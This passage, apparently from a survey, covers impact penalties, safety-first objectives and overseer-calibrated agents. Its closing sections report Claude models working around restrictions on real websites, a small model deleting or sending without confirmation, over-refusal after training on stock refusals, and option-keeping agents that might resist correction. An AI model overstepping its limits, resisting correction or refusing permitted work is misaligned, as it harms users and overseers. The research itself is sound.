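The penalty now grows with the damage, but not in proportion to it. Suppose a room contains many vases, the agent could break any of them later, and distance doesn't matter. Each broken vase halves the number of states that the agent can still reach. If the baseline is doing nothing at the current step, the penalty is 0.5 for breaking the first vase, 0.25 for the second and about 0.001 for the tenth, so an agent that has to break a few vases has little reason to spare the rest.

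The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to stop changes it didn't cause. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it takes a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer can eat it. If the baseline is the result of doing nothing from the start, the agent may undo its own work. In another test, it earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken without its help. The 2018 paper therefore recommends comparing each state with the result of skipping only the latest action.

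Attainable utility preservation (AUP) replaces the states with $n$ other reward functions, which can be random. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, define the penalised reward as

$$r(s,a)-\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\big|Q_k(s,a)-Q_k(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

Here $r$ is the task reward and $\lambda$ is the weight. $Q_k(s,a)$ is the most reward of kind $k$ that the agent could still collect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\varnothing$ means doing nothing for one step. Because of the absolute value, the penalty applies when the agent gains abilities as well as when it loses them.

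Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from a reason why side effects matter: people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. An agent that has broken a vase can't put flowers in it. In each state $s$, the agent therefore gets an extra reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task:

$$\beta\,D(s)\;\mathbb E_{g\sim F}\big[V_g(s)\big]$$

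The future task is to reach a state $g$ drawn at random from the distribution $F$. The value $V_g(s)$ is higher the sooner the agent could reach $g$ from $s$. $D(s)$ is 1 when the current task is over and $1-\gamma$ before that.

This reward alone would again lead the agent to take food away from people, since it can't do a later task with food that someone has eaten. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by imagining a second agent that has done nothing since the start. The real agent gets full credit for a future task if it could finish it at least as fast as the idle one. They prove that, in deterministic environments, this removes the incentive to interfere. In those environments, the reward produces the same incentives as relative reachability.

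| Method | What it measures | What it compares the outcome with | Changes that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | Ability to reach every state | Skipping the latest action, in the recommended version | Losses |
| AUP | Ability to earn other rewards | Doing nothing for one step | Losses and gains |
| Future tasks, with the idle agent | Ability to complete a random later task | Doing nothing since the start | Losses |

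The two papers on reachability and future tasks recommend different baselines, and an example shows why. Suppose an agent opens the front door to go to the shop, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. If the baseline skips only the latest action, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. After that, the vase would break even if the agent did nothing more, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. If the baseline is that the agent never left the house, the vase stays intact, so the agent has a reason to close the door. But closing the door undoes an effect of the agent's own action, just as putting the vase back on the belt does, and the formula doesn't distinguish the helpful correction from the harmful one.

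Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest weight at which the agent still completes its task. Completing the task therefore takes priority over avoiding side effects, as it would in a ranking, but completing it quickly does not. The agent may take a long detour to preserve unlikely future tasks, and no slack parameter limits the delay.

### A route that no weight selects

In the original three-route example, every route is best at some weight. A small change to the room is enough to end that. Let the edge route take 13 minutes and do 4 units of damage:

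| Route | Time | Damage | Total cost at weight $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight over the rug | 10 minutes | 6 units | $10+6w$ |
| Along the edge | 13 minutes | 4 units | $13+4w$ |
| Around the rug | 15 minutes | none | $15$ |

The edge route beats the straight one only if $w$ is above 1.5, and it beats the way around only if $w$ is below 0.5. No weight satisfies both conditions, so the planner never chooses the edge route. As the weight rises, it switches from the straight route to the way around at $w=5/6$. Yet neither of these routes dominates the edge route, and a planner that chooses among fixed routes will take the edge route with a slack of 3 minutes.

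Supporters of weights have a good reply. On a graph of time against damage, the edge route lies above the straight line between the other two, so a random choice between those two does better. If the robot goes straight with probability 0.4 and around with probability 0.6, then

$$0.4(10)+0.6(15)=13,\qquad 0.4(6)+0.6(0)=2.4$$

This mixed plan has the same expected time as the edge route, but its expected damage is 2.4 units instead of 4. A planner that can randomise would therefore reject the edge route too, even with 3 minutes of slack. A weight of $5/6$ also makes the mixed plan optimal.

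At a weight of $5/6$, however, every mix of the two routes has a total cost of 15, from always crossing the rug to never crossing it. Something else, such as a limit on time, has to determine the proportions.

The reply also assumes that only averages matter. The mixed plan does 6 units of damage on two deliveries in five. If the rug can recover from 4 units but not from 6, its owner has good reason to want the edge route, and no weight on damage will make the planner choose that route.

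### What a single reward cannot express

Wray and colleagues proved in 2015 that weighting the objectives can fail to produce the best policy of a lexicographic MDP. Their proof uses no slack but relies on a ranking of objectives that differs between states. For example, no single weight on damage gives the right choice in both an empty hall, where time comes first, and a nursery, where damage comes first. In the hall, the robot should refuse a detour that takes 1 minute and prevents 4 units of damage, which requires a weight below 0.25. In the nursery, it should accept a detour that takes 3 minutes and prevents 1 unit, which requires a weight above 3.

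A weight that changed from room to room would solve this problem. If a strict ranking is the same everywhere, a small enough weight selects the best policy in any finite problem. At a weight of 0.01, for example, the robot would choose the cleaner of two ten-minute routes but wouldn't take a tenth of a minute longer to prevent 6 units of damage. So the 2015 proof doesn't rule out using a weight when the strict ranking is the same everywhere.

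In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) apply a stricter test by asking when a single Markovian reward, which depends only on the current state and action, can put all policies in the same order as a rule that combines several objectives. They prove that it can do so only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes strict rankings of the objectives. It also excludes rules that require one objective to reach a threshold before they maximise another. Slack takes this form once the planner has computed the fastest time.

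The changed room shows why strict rankings fail this test. A mix of the other two routes averages 13.01 minutes and 2.39 units of damage. Under a strict ranking, the edge route ranks above this mix because it is a hundredth of a minute faster. With any weight above about 0.006, the mix ranks higher. Mixes that average closer to 13 minutes rule out smaller weights too, and at a weight of zero the damage doesn't count.

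This result matters less to someone who cares only about the best policy. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that for any fixed policy, some reward function makes that policy optimal. A designer could get the edge route by penalising every step that leaves it, but would have to know beforehand that the edge route was right. They defend the higher standard by arguing that planners often can't find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

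They also prove a result about instructions that concern what an agent *could* do, such as "always be able to return to the start". An ordinary reward can express such an instruction in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in every environment unless the instruction doesn't really depend on the environment. Impact penalties are instructions of this kind. For example, dirtying a rug makes many states unreachable in a house without a carpet cleaner but few in a house with one, so the planner has to compute the penalty separately for each house.

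### When the true objective comes to light later

Turner and colleagues suggest that a negative side effect is one that reduces how well the agent could still serve the true reward function, which the agent doesn't yet know. On that definition, nobody can specify the side-effect objective without considering how the stated task might be wrong. This casts doubt on the assumption, shared by all the arguments for separation, that the task and its side effects are distinct.

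In the model, a person knows the true reward function $R$. The agent knows only a probability distribution $\mathcal D$ over reward functions. At some random time $t$, which the agent can't influence, the person reveals $R$, and from then on the agent follows the best policy for it. The open question is how to act before that. Turner and colleagues prove that the agent should maximise a sum of two terms, which in an equivalent form from their proof are

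$$\mathbb E\left[\sum_{i=0}^{t-1}\gamma^i\,\bar R(s_i)\;+\;\gamma^t\,V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_t)\right]$$

$\bar R$ is the average of the possible reward functions. $V^*_{\mathcal D}(s)$ is the best value the agent could achieve from state $s$ once it knew the true reward function, averaged over the same possibilities. In the proof, the agent's actions before time $t$ can't depend on the true reward, so only the average reward matters. After that, the agent knows the true reward and does as well as its current state allows.

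If the person has the same probability $p$ of revealing the objective at every step, the problem reduces to an ordinary MDP, which standard methods solve efficiently. The reward then looks like an impact penalty:

$$\bar R(s_i)-\frac{p}{1-p}\Big(\mathbb E\big[V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_i^{\varnothing})\big]-V^*_{\mathcal D}(s_i)\Big)$$

where $s_i^{\varnothing}$ is the state that a baseline policy would have reached by step $i$, and the discount factor becomes $(1-p)\gamma$. The weight is no longer a matter of taste. It is the odds that the correction arrives at a given step: 1 to 9 if $p$ is 10%, and even odds if $p$ is 50%.

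The baseline term is the same whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The baseline does affect this in relative reachability and AUP, because those formulas ignore or penalise gains. Turner and colleagues have not derived either penalty from their model, and they say that choosing a baseline is still "more of an art than a science".

The original three routes show how uncertainty about the task can determine the weight. Suppose the robot's instructions mention only time, but there is a probability $q$ that its owner will say after the delivery that each unit of damage is as bad as 2 minutes of delay. If nobody can clean the rug, each unit of damage carries an expected penalty of $2q$ minutes. The robot should go straight if $q$ is below 25%, along the edge if $q$ is between 25% and 75%, and around if $q$ is above 75%. If the robot could clean up afterwards in half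 a minute per unit, the expected penalty would never exceed half a minute per unit, and no other route would beat the straight one.

A slack of 2 minutes doesn't account for the doubt or the possibility of cleaning. It protects performance on the stated task, and that protection is worth less if the statement is likely to be wrong. This objection applies less to Saisubramanian and colleagues, who assume that the robot's task model is correct and lacks only the side effects. It is stronger when a designer has written down a rough stand-in for what people want.

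The model needs someone to supply the distribution $\mathcal D$, which Turner and colleagues agree is hard. The weighted sum still sets no limit on the delay. Turner and colleagues also warn that an agent that tries to keep its options open might prevent people from correcting it, a possibility the model excludes by assumption.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in two small gridworlds. The agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner in one, and without bumping into a person walking back and forth in the other. They scored each agent as if it learned the true objective at step 10. Over 1,000 random objectives, AUP beat an agent without a penalty 78% of the time in the crate world, but only 49% of the time in the other. They don't know why the results differ.

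When the true objective penalised the side effect, AUP led by 472 points in one world and 495 in the other. With the discount factor of 0.996, a penalty of 2 on every step adds up to 500, so AUP led mostly because it avoided the side effect and the other agent didn't. A more informative test reversed the true objective. AUP then lost by only 2 and 20 points, so it had kept the ability to do the opposite of what its designers first asked for.

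### Counting what others can no longer do

An agent's own abilities are an imperfect guide to the harm it does. A tall robot that puts an object on a high shelf can still reach it, but shorter agents can't. The example comes from Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (2022), who work in symbolic planning. There, a state is a list of true facts, and each action adds facts to the list or deletes them. One of their test problems has a truck that leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. They define three kinds of side effect:

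| Kind | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Facts that change although the goal doesn't mention them | A square is now oily |
| Goal | Goals that another agent could achieve before the plan but can't achieve after it | The beaver has no path to the tree |
| Policy | Particular ways of achieving a goal that no longer work | Oil covers the raccoon's usual path to the fountain, but another path remains |

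Klassen and colleagues find the plan with the fewest side effects by searching for the plan with the lowest total cost. The robot's ordinary actions have zero cost. After reaching the goal, the plan must check off every item on a list, such as the other agents' goals. Checking off a goal that is still achievable also has zero cost, while checking off one that isn't adds a set weight. If the weights are the probabilities that each goal comes next, the lowest-cost plan is the one least likely to leave the next agent unable to achieve its goal.

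Reaching the goal therefore comes first and side effects second, while the cost of the plan doesn't count. The robot would go around the rug even if that took ten hours. Klassen and colleagues leave action costs to future work. A tiny cost per action would make the planner choose the shorter of two plans with equal side effects. If each side effect costs 1 and no sensible plan has more than 100 actions, 0.001 per action is small enough that length never outweighs a side effect. Limiting how long the robot can take to avoid a side effect would still require something like slack.

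On the truck problem, the ordinary plan blocked all three of the animals' goals. The plan meant to preserve goals blocked only one, but planning time rose from 0.5 to 38 seconds. Minimising the number of changed facts was a poor substitute for preserving goals. It reduced the changes from 17 to 13, but the resulting plan still blocked all three goals. On another problem, it reduced the changes from 6 to 2, but the plan blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open.

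The evidence for preserving goals is limited, though. The ordinary plans blocked goals in only 5 of the 12 problems, and three of those are the same problem with different numbers of irrelevant objects. The method also assumes that the other agents wait until the robot has finished.

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, use a weighted sum for the same purpose in reinforcement learning. When the agent finishes its task in state $s'$, it receives an additional reward of

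$$\gamma\,\alpha_2\sum_V P(V)\,\min\big(V(s'),V(s_0)\big)$$

Each $V$ is a possible measure of how well others could do from a given state, and $P(V)$ is its probability. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_2$ sets how much others count, and a similar coefficient multiplies the agent's own reward. Because of the minimum, the agent loses reward for leaving others worse off than at the start but gains none for leaving them better off. In a version without the minimum, the agent also gains reward for helping.

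The agent receives this reward only at the end, so if it expects the reward to be negative, it may prefer never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that it will finish if its own task gives a negative reward at every step, there is no discounting, and some policy is sure to finish from every state. The robot beside the rug could wait forever for a similar reason.

### Adjusting the weight during use

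Few users could say what weight they want, but many could say how often they will tolerate a dirty rug. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, start from that figure and let a controller find the weight. Their method generalises AUP by replacing the other reward functions with any set of overseers, meaning programs or models that give each action a score. In state $s$, the agent picks the action $a$ that maximises

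$$U(s,a)-\lambda_t\sum_i\big|q_i(s,a)-q_i(s,a_0)\big|$$

$U$ is the agent's own score for the action, $q_i$ is the score from overseer $i$, and $a_0$ is a safe default action. After each decision, the controller observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and changes the weight:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta(\ell_t-\alpha)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target for the average loss and $\eta$ is the step size. Harm raises the weight, and each harmless decision lowers it slightly.

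Suppose the robot is in the changed room, with the way around as the default and one overseer that reports the damage. The loss is 1 whenever the robot dirties the rug, the target is 10%, the step size is 0.1 and the weight starts at zero. The robot crosses the rug on its first ten deliveries, and each crossing raises the weight by 0.09. The weight is then 0.90, which is above $5/6$, so the robot starts going around. Each clean delivery lowers the weight by 0.01 until it falls to 0.83, and the robot crosses again. From then on, it crosses on one delivery in ten.

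A fixed weight of $5/6$ couldn't determine how often the robot should cross. The controller gets the proportion of crossings right by moving the weight above and below that value. In effect, the user has set a limit on how often harm occurs.

Overman and Bayati prove that after decisions 0 to $t$, the average loss is at most

$$\alpha+\frac{(\bar\lambda-\lambda_0)/\eta+1}{t+1}$$

where $\bar\lambda$ is a weight high enough to make the agent choose the default everywhere. In the example, the bound after 100 deliveries is 19.3%, and the robot has dirtied the rug on 19 of them. Most of the excess over 10% comes from the first ten deliveries. Starting at a weight of 0.9 would avoid them, but only someone who already knew roughly the right weight would choose that value.

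The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one an opponent chose. It requires a finite set of states and actions, a default action that never causes a loss, and a starting weight no more than $\eta$ above $\bar\lambda$. The overseers must also give every other action a penalty above zero. If they can't see the rug, crossing it has no penalty, and no weight will stop the robot from crossing it. The controller has to observe the loss after each decision. Delays of up to $D$ decisions add at most $D/(t+1)$ to the bound, while errors that consistently understate the harm can leave a lasting excess.

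Overman and Bayati tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games in which players can get ahead by lying, stealing or hurting others. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played, and five overseers based on the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 each watched for one kind of wrong. The default was the available action with the fewest violations, and the loss counted only violations beyond that number. Over ten runs of 100 steps in one game, the averages were:

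| Setting | Violation rate | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the default action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

The rates came close to the targets, and a target of 15% did not reduce the player's reward, so much of the harm in this game could be avoided without doing worse at the task. Stricter targets did reduce the reward, and nothing in the method limits how far it can fall. Control was also easier in this test than it would be in a house. Separate calls to Sonnet 4.5 counted the violations for every available action, so the controller always had a default and an immediate loss to work with, whereas a household robot may not learn about a stain until its owner comes home.

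Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes, because it controls only a long-run rate. The controller raises the weight after a loss, which is too late if the first loss is a serious injury.

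## Ranking safety above the task

When the possible harm is a serious injury, the planner can reverse the order. It first finds the plans with the lowest chance of injury, and then picks the fastest of them. Suppose someone is lying on the rug, and the robot has a 1% chance of injuring them on the straight route, 0.1% on the edge route and none on the way around. The robot goes around, even if that takes an hour.

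In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) work out which preferences lead to this kind of ranking. They start from expected utility theory, the usual argument for describing goals with a single number.

### From preferences to numbers

The theory concerns lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes. A delivery with a 1% chance of injury is a lottery. Write $A\succsim B$ if someone considers $A$ at least as good as $B$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proposed four axioms for rational preferences:

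| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries, the person prefers one or is indifferent |
| Transitivity | If $A\succsim B$ and $B\succsim C$, then $A\succsim C$ |
| Independence | Mixing $A$ and $B$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, does not change their order |
| Continuity | If $A\succsim B\succsim C$, some mixture of $A$ and $C$ is exactly as good as $B$ |

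Preferences satisfy all four axioms exactly when there is a number $u(o)$ for each outcome $o$ such that the lottery with the higher expected number is always the better one:

$$A\succsim B\iff\sum_o A(o)\,u(o)\ \ge\ \sum_o B(o)\,u(o)$$

One number is enough because continuity lets us measure the value of every outcome in terms of risk. For example, there must be some chance of injury at which a person is indifferent between a certain 15-minute delivery and a gamble that ends in either a 10-minute delivery or an injury.

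Hausner showed in 1954 that without continuity, if the other three axioms hold and the number of outcomes is finite, each outcome has a list of numbers instead of one. The lottery with the higher expected first number is better, and the second number matters only if the expected first numbers are equal. So if preferences satisfy the other three axioms but no single number can represent them, they must be lexicographic.

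### The safety-first axiom

Hausner's theorem doesn't determine how long the list is or what its entries mean. Shakerinava and colleagues settle both by adding an axiom about one critically unsafe outcome, $o^\dagger$. For all lotteries $A$ and $B$ that can't lead to it, and for every $\varepsilon>0$,

$$\varepsilon\,o^\dagger+(1-\varepsilon)A\ \prec\ B$$

Here $A$ can be the best safe result and $B$ the worst safe result. Adding any chance of the unsafe outcome to $A$ makes it worse than $B$.

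Ranking safety above the task violates continuity. The 10-minute delivery is better than the 15-minute one if it carries no chance of injury but worse if it carries any chance at all, so no probability of injury makes the two equally good.

The axiom applies only to choices between a risky plan and a safe one, but independence extends it to pairs of risky plans. Suppose plan A has a 1% chance of injury and plan B has 2%. Both include a 1% chance of injury, so independence lets us set that part aside and compare the other 99%. There, A is safe and B still has a 1 in 99 chance of injury, so by the axiom A is better, however slow it is.

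If the four original axioms still hold among safe outcomes, the list has exactly two entries:

$$u(o)=\begin{cases}(0,\;u'(o)) & \text{if } o \text{ is safe}\\ (-1,\;0) & \text{if } o \text{ is unsafe}\end{cases}$$

where $u'$ is an ordinary utility for the task. A lottery that is safe with probability $\alpha$, and then gives the safe lottery $A$, has the utility $(\alpha-1,\ \alpha\,u'(A))$. The first entry is the chance of an accident with a minus sign. The second is the average task utility, with an accident counting as zero. The planner looks at the second entry only when two plans are equally safe, so the factor $\alpha$ is the same for both and doesn't affect their order.

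For a series of events, Shakerinava and colleagues add that past events do not change preferences about the future. The utility of a safe event $e$ followed by a sequence $\tau$ is then

$$u(e\cdot\tau)=\big(u_1(\tau),\ \ (1+u_1(\tau))\,r(e)+\gamma(e)\,u_2(\tau)\big)$$

unless $e$ ends the task. $r(e)$ is the reward for the event, and $\gamma(e)$ is a discount factor that can vary between events. The term $1+u_1(\tau)$ is the chance that the rest of the trip is safe. The robot therefore gets credit for a push only if no accident follows, and an injury on the last push cancels everything it has earned. Most earlier lexicographic MDPs add up each objective separately, so they can't express this.

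### Two rewards and three risky squares

Shakerinava and colleagues illustrate the ranking with an agent that has four steps on a small grid. Each time it leaves a green, red or blue square, there is a 10% chance that something unsafe happens. Grey squares give rewards, with the higher reward on the right. From the green square, the best policy goes left, giving up the higher reward for safety. From the red square, both directions are equally safe, so it goes right for the higher reward.

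A row of five squares fits this description. The leftmost square has a small reward, the next three are green, red and blue, and the rightmost has a large reward.

| Start | Chance of staying safe, going left | Chance of staying safe, going right | Best direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 90% | 72.9% | Left |
| Red | 81% | 81% | Right |
| Blue | 72.9% | 90% | Right |

An ordinary reward with a large penalty for accidents can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the agent collects a reward on arrival, either 1 on the left or 10 on the right. From the green square, the expected reward is 0.9 on the left and 7.29 on the right, but going right raises the risk of an accident by 17.1 percentage points. A penalty above about 37 makes the agent go left. If the reward on the right were 100, the penalty would have to exceed 421.

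So a large enough penalty works on any one grid, but no finite penalty works on every grid. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that a single reward may be enough when the environment is known and fixed. Their argument for two numbers applies when a designer has to state the preferences before knowing the agent's environment.

### One policy for every starting state

An ordinary MDP with discounting has a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that this also holds for a strict ranking of objectives without slack, as long as every objective discounts the future. The proof discards the suboptimal actions for each objective in turn, as lexicographic value iteration does with no slack. All policies that use only the remaining actions do equally well on the higher-ranked objectives, so optimizing the next objective is an ordinary MDP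 problem with fewer actions.

The discount condition excludes the safety-first ranking itself. In that ranking, a late injury is as bad as an early one, so the first entry has a multiplier of exactly 1. The conclusion still holds in a finite problem if the task rewards are discounted, but it needs a separate argument. Let $v(s)$ be the lowest achievable chance of an accident from state $s$, and suppose the robot always picks an action that keeps this chance at its minimum. Then for any number of steps $n$,

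$$v(s_0)=\Pr(\text{accident within } n \text{ steps})+\mathbb E\big[v(S_n)\,\mathbf 1\{\text{no accident so far}\}\big]$$

The last term can't be negative, so the chance of an accident within $n$ steps is at most $v(s_0)$ for every $n$. The robot can therefore choose freely among these actions to do its task well. This argument would fail if the top objective were to reach a goal, because the robot could wait forever without lowering its best chance of success, and so never reach the goal.

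A constrained MDP may have no policy that is best from every starting state. Suppose a robot starts some deliveries in the room with the rug, where it can go straight over the rug or all the way around it. It starts the others in a bare room, where a delivery takes 10 minutes and does no damage. The cap on average damage is 3 units per delivery.

| Share of deliveries starting in the rug room | How often the robot crosses the rug from there | Average time | Average time if it must always make the same choice |
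|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Always | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 51% | 98% | 10.05 minutes | 12.55 minutes |
| 80% | 62.5% | 11.5 minutes | 14 minutes |
| 100% | 50% | 12.5 minutes | 15 minutes |

The rug room is the same in every row, but the best behaviour in it depends on how often the robot starts somewhere else. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári (2020) gives a two-state problem with the same structure and points out that ruling out random choices can reduce performance by as much as the whole difference between the best and worst policies. In the 51% row, the robot that must always make the same choice has to go around every time, which is its slowest option.

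The robot could instead remember where it started and follow a separate plan for each start. Tercan and Ozay (2025) note in *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes* that this policy is robust to any mix of starts but requires solving one problem per starting state, which is intractable when there are many. It also gives up the benefit of averaging. When half the deliveries start in the rug room, this robot would cross on only half of those, and the average delivery would take 11.25 minutes instead of 10. Tercan and Ozay derive limits on how much a new plan could gain when the mix of starts changes, so a user can tell whether replanning is worthwhile.

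Shakerinava and colleagues trace the difference to the axioms. A strict ranking violates only continuity, while a constrained MDP violates independence as well. The rug room shows both violations:

- **Independence.** Always crossing does 6 units of damage and breaks the cap. Tossing a coin between crossing and going around does 3 units on average and meets it, so the coin toss is better. Now let half the deliveries start in the bare room under either plan. The averages fall to 3 and 1.5 units, both plans meet the cap, and always crossing is better because it is faster.
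- **Continuity.** The coin toss is better than always going around, which is better than always crossing. But the coin toss is exactly at the cap, so mixing in any extra chance of crossing breaks it. No mixture of the coin toss and always crossing is exactly as good as going around.

Slack over the whole plan has the same drawbacks, because it is a cap on the loss in the higher-ranked objective.

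### When risks almost tie

If safety strictly outranks the task, the task only matters when two plans are equally safe, and two plans rarely have exactly the same risk. Suppose one delivery route takes an hour and has a 1 in a million chance of injuring someone, while another takes 10 minutes and has a 1.000001 in a million chance. The robot takes the hour-long route. Over a trillion deliveries, this prevents one injury on average and adds 50 trillion minutes of delivery time, or about 95 million years.

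Few people's preferences satisfy the safety-first axiom. Anyone who drives to a shop accepts a small chance of injuring someone in return for groceries, and the axiom forbids that trade if staying at home is safe.

The row of squares is just as sensitive. If the risk of leaving the blue square rises from 10% to 10.01%, an agent on the red square turns left and gives up the large reward to reduce its risk by 0.009 percentage points. A robot that learns its risks from data will almost never estimate exactly the same risk for two equally safe routes, so random error will decide which one it takes. And if standing still is perfectly safe while every route has some risk, the robot will never move.

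Shakerinava and colleagues concede that lexicographic objectives are appropriate only when people can't trade one objective for another, and that such cases may be less common in practice. However, ties are common when many plans have no risk. In another of their examples, an agent has to reach a target past an unsafe region, and its risk is the share of its path inside the region. Every path that avoids the region has zero risk, so the agent can take the shortest one.

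### Giving the task more influence

One reply to the objection is to accept any risk within some slack of the lowest possible. The price is that the choice then depends on options the robot doesn't use. Take a slack of 0.5 in a million and three routes:

| Route | Time | Chance of injury, per million deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 15 minutes | 1.0 |
| Medium | 12 minutes | 1.4 |
| Fast | 10 minutes | 1.8 |

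With all three routes open, the limit is 1.5 and the robot takes the medium route. If someone closes the slow route, which the robot wasn't using, the lowest available risk becomes 1.4, so the limit rises to 1.9 and the robot switches to the riskier fast route.

Treating any two routes within 0.5 of each other as tied doesn't help, because it makes the preferences intransitive. The medium route beats the slow one and the fast route beats the medium one, but the slow route beats the fast one.

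A fixed risk threshold avoids both problems because whether a route is acceptable doesn't depend on the alternatives. But it gives the robot no incentive to reduce risk below the threshold. If the limit is 2 in a million, the robot will choose a route with a risk of 1.9 in a million over one with a risk of 0.1 in a million to save one second. Small risks also add up. At 1 in a million per delivery, the chance of at least one injury in a million deliveries is 63%.

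The remaining option is to reserve the top rank for a few events, such as serious injury, and trade off everything else. Harms not on the list then get no special protection. This option also helps only if most plans have zero chance of the listed events, but a careful model of a moving robot would give almost every plan some small chance of hurting someone. The modeller would have to round these chances down to zero, which amounts to a threshold that the user can't see.

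Ranking safety above the task works better in this respect when safety is defined by rules about actions, such as a rule that the robot must not enter the nursery. A plan either breaks the rule or doesn't, and a great many plans don't, so the planner can choose among those by how well they do the task. However, such rules cover only the harms that someone has foreseen and connected to a particular action.

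### Rules for agents that use tools

Developers face the same choice with agents built on language models. These agents use tools to send emails, change calendars or delete files. They seldom have a reliable estimate of each action's risk, but their developers can give them rules.

Zhou, Chen and He (2026), in *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization*, propose that an agent should work out which rules apply before it weighs anything else. In outline, the agent would:

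1. List the possible actions, including asking a question, refusing, and passing the decision to a person.
2. Estimate how each action scores on the relevant objectives, such as helpfulness, truthfulness and privacy.
3. Determine from the context which constraints are active.
4. Remove the actions that violate an active constraint.
5. Weigh the softer aims to choose among the rest.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free up disk space. The agent can delete old files in the user's own folder. In a shared folder, a constraint protects other people's data, so the agent rules out deletion and asks first.

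Zhou and colleagues prove that a fixed weighted sum can't always handle both cases. If deleting and asking have the same scores in both folders, the sum ranks them the same way both times, which is wrong in one of the folders. As with the empty hall and the nursery in the previous section, the problem disappears if the scores account for whatever activates the constraint. Zhou and colleagues agree, and consider it harder to decide what to include than to choose the weights.

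When questions and refusals count as actions, the filter should rarely leave the agent with nothing to do. But the problem of near-ties returns when the agent isn't sure whether a constraint applies. If a 0.1% chance that a file belongs to someone else is enough to block deletion, the agent will ask about nearly every file. If it isn't enough, someone has to choose a threshold. Zhou and colleagues let uncertainty trigger a question but don't specify how much is needed. Their test for when a single score is good enough also has a threshold, because it lets the agent violate active constraints with a small probability $\epsilon$.

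### Teaching small models what their tools change

An agent can apply a rule about deletion only if it recognises which tools delete things. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, built a simulated office, EffectWorld, in which each tool has one of four declared effects:

| Effect | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Pure: uses only its inputs | Work out the date of "next Friday" | Not needed if the answer is already known |
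| Read: looks something up | List emails | Don't repeat unless something has changed |
| Write: makes a change that one can correct later | Move an event | Read the current state first |
| Destructive: makes a change that nobody can undo | Send an email, delete an event | Propose it and wait for confirmation |

An action's type depends on its consequences. Sending an email only adds a message to the mailbox, but it counts as destructive because the recipients will have read it. A program can replay the agent's actions to check whether they followed the rules, so no person or other model needs to judge them.

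Before Kovalenko and Redchych fine-tuned it, a language model with 4 billion parameters took 94 destructive actions without confirmation in 498 tasks. It asked before about two thirds of deletions but rarely before sending anything. They trained it to imitate a mix of correct solutions and public examples of tool use. On new tasks of the same kinds, the violations disappeared and the success rate rose from 53% to 99%. On a harder set with unfamiliar kinds of task, violations fell from 0.15 to 0.003 per task and the success rate rose from 52% to about 81%.

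The model's improved behavior transferred only partly to a simulated online shop with entirely new tools. The success rate rose from 74% to 83%, but the model often failed to ask for confirmation because it had learned to associate asking with the names of the office tools. Writing each tool's effect into its description and renaming some of the tools during training helped only a little.

These results show that small models can learn rules about side effects, but they don't test whether the models rank safety above the task. EffectWorld counts a task as a success only if the agent reaches the goal, changes nothing else and follows the rules. A finished task with an unconfirmed deletion and a task that the agent abandons safely both count as failures, whereas a strict ranking would put the safe failure higher. The simulated user also approves every proposal, so asking for permission rarely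 stops the agent from finishing.

Kovalenko and Redchych also found that training can make a model too cautious. Some of the public examples contained stock refusals, in which an assistant replies that it has no suitable tool. After training on them, the model stopped using tools even when it should have used them. Its accuracy on one part of a standard test of tool use fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, even though it solved more than 99% of the familiar office tasks without breaking a rule. Tests in EffectWorld alone would not have revealed the problem. Removing the refusals from the training data brought the accuracy back to 84.8%.

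### A written ranking and the behaviour of current models

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, a draft from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Under the draft, Microsoft's models must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the code should guide the development of models from 2027.

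A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude models had done things they should not have on real websites. In most of them, the model worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal. Anthropic's earlier *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which followed more serious incidents in the summer, had named "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task" as one of two alignment problems behind those incidents.

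The cases show that current models sometimes finish a task by working around a restriction, which Microsoft's rule forbids. They don't show how often this happens. "Most" refers to the cases that Anthropic collected, and those could be almost all workarounds even if a model stopped at 999 out of 1,000 restrictions.

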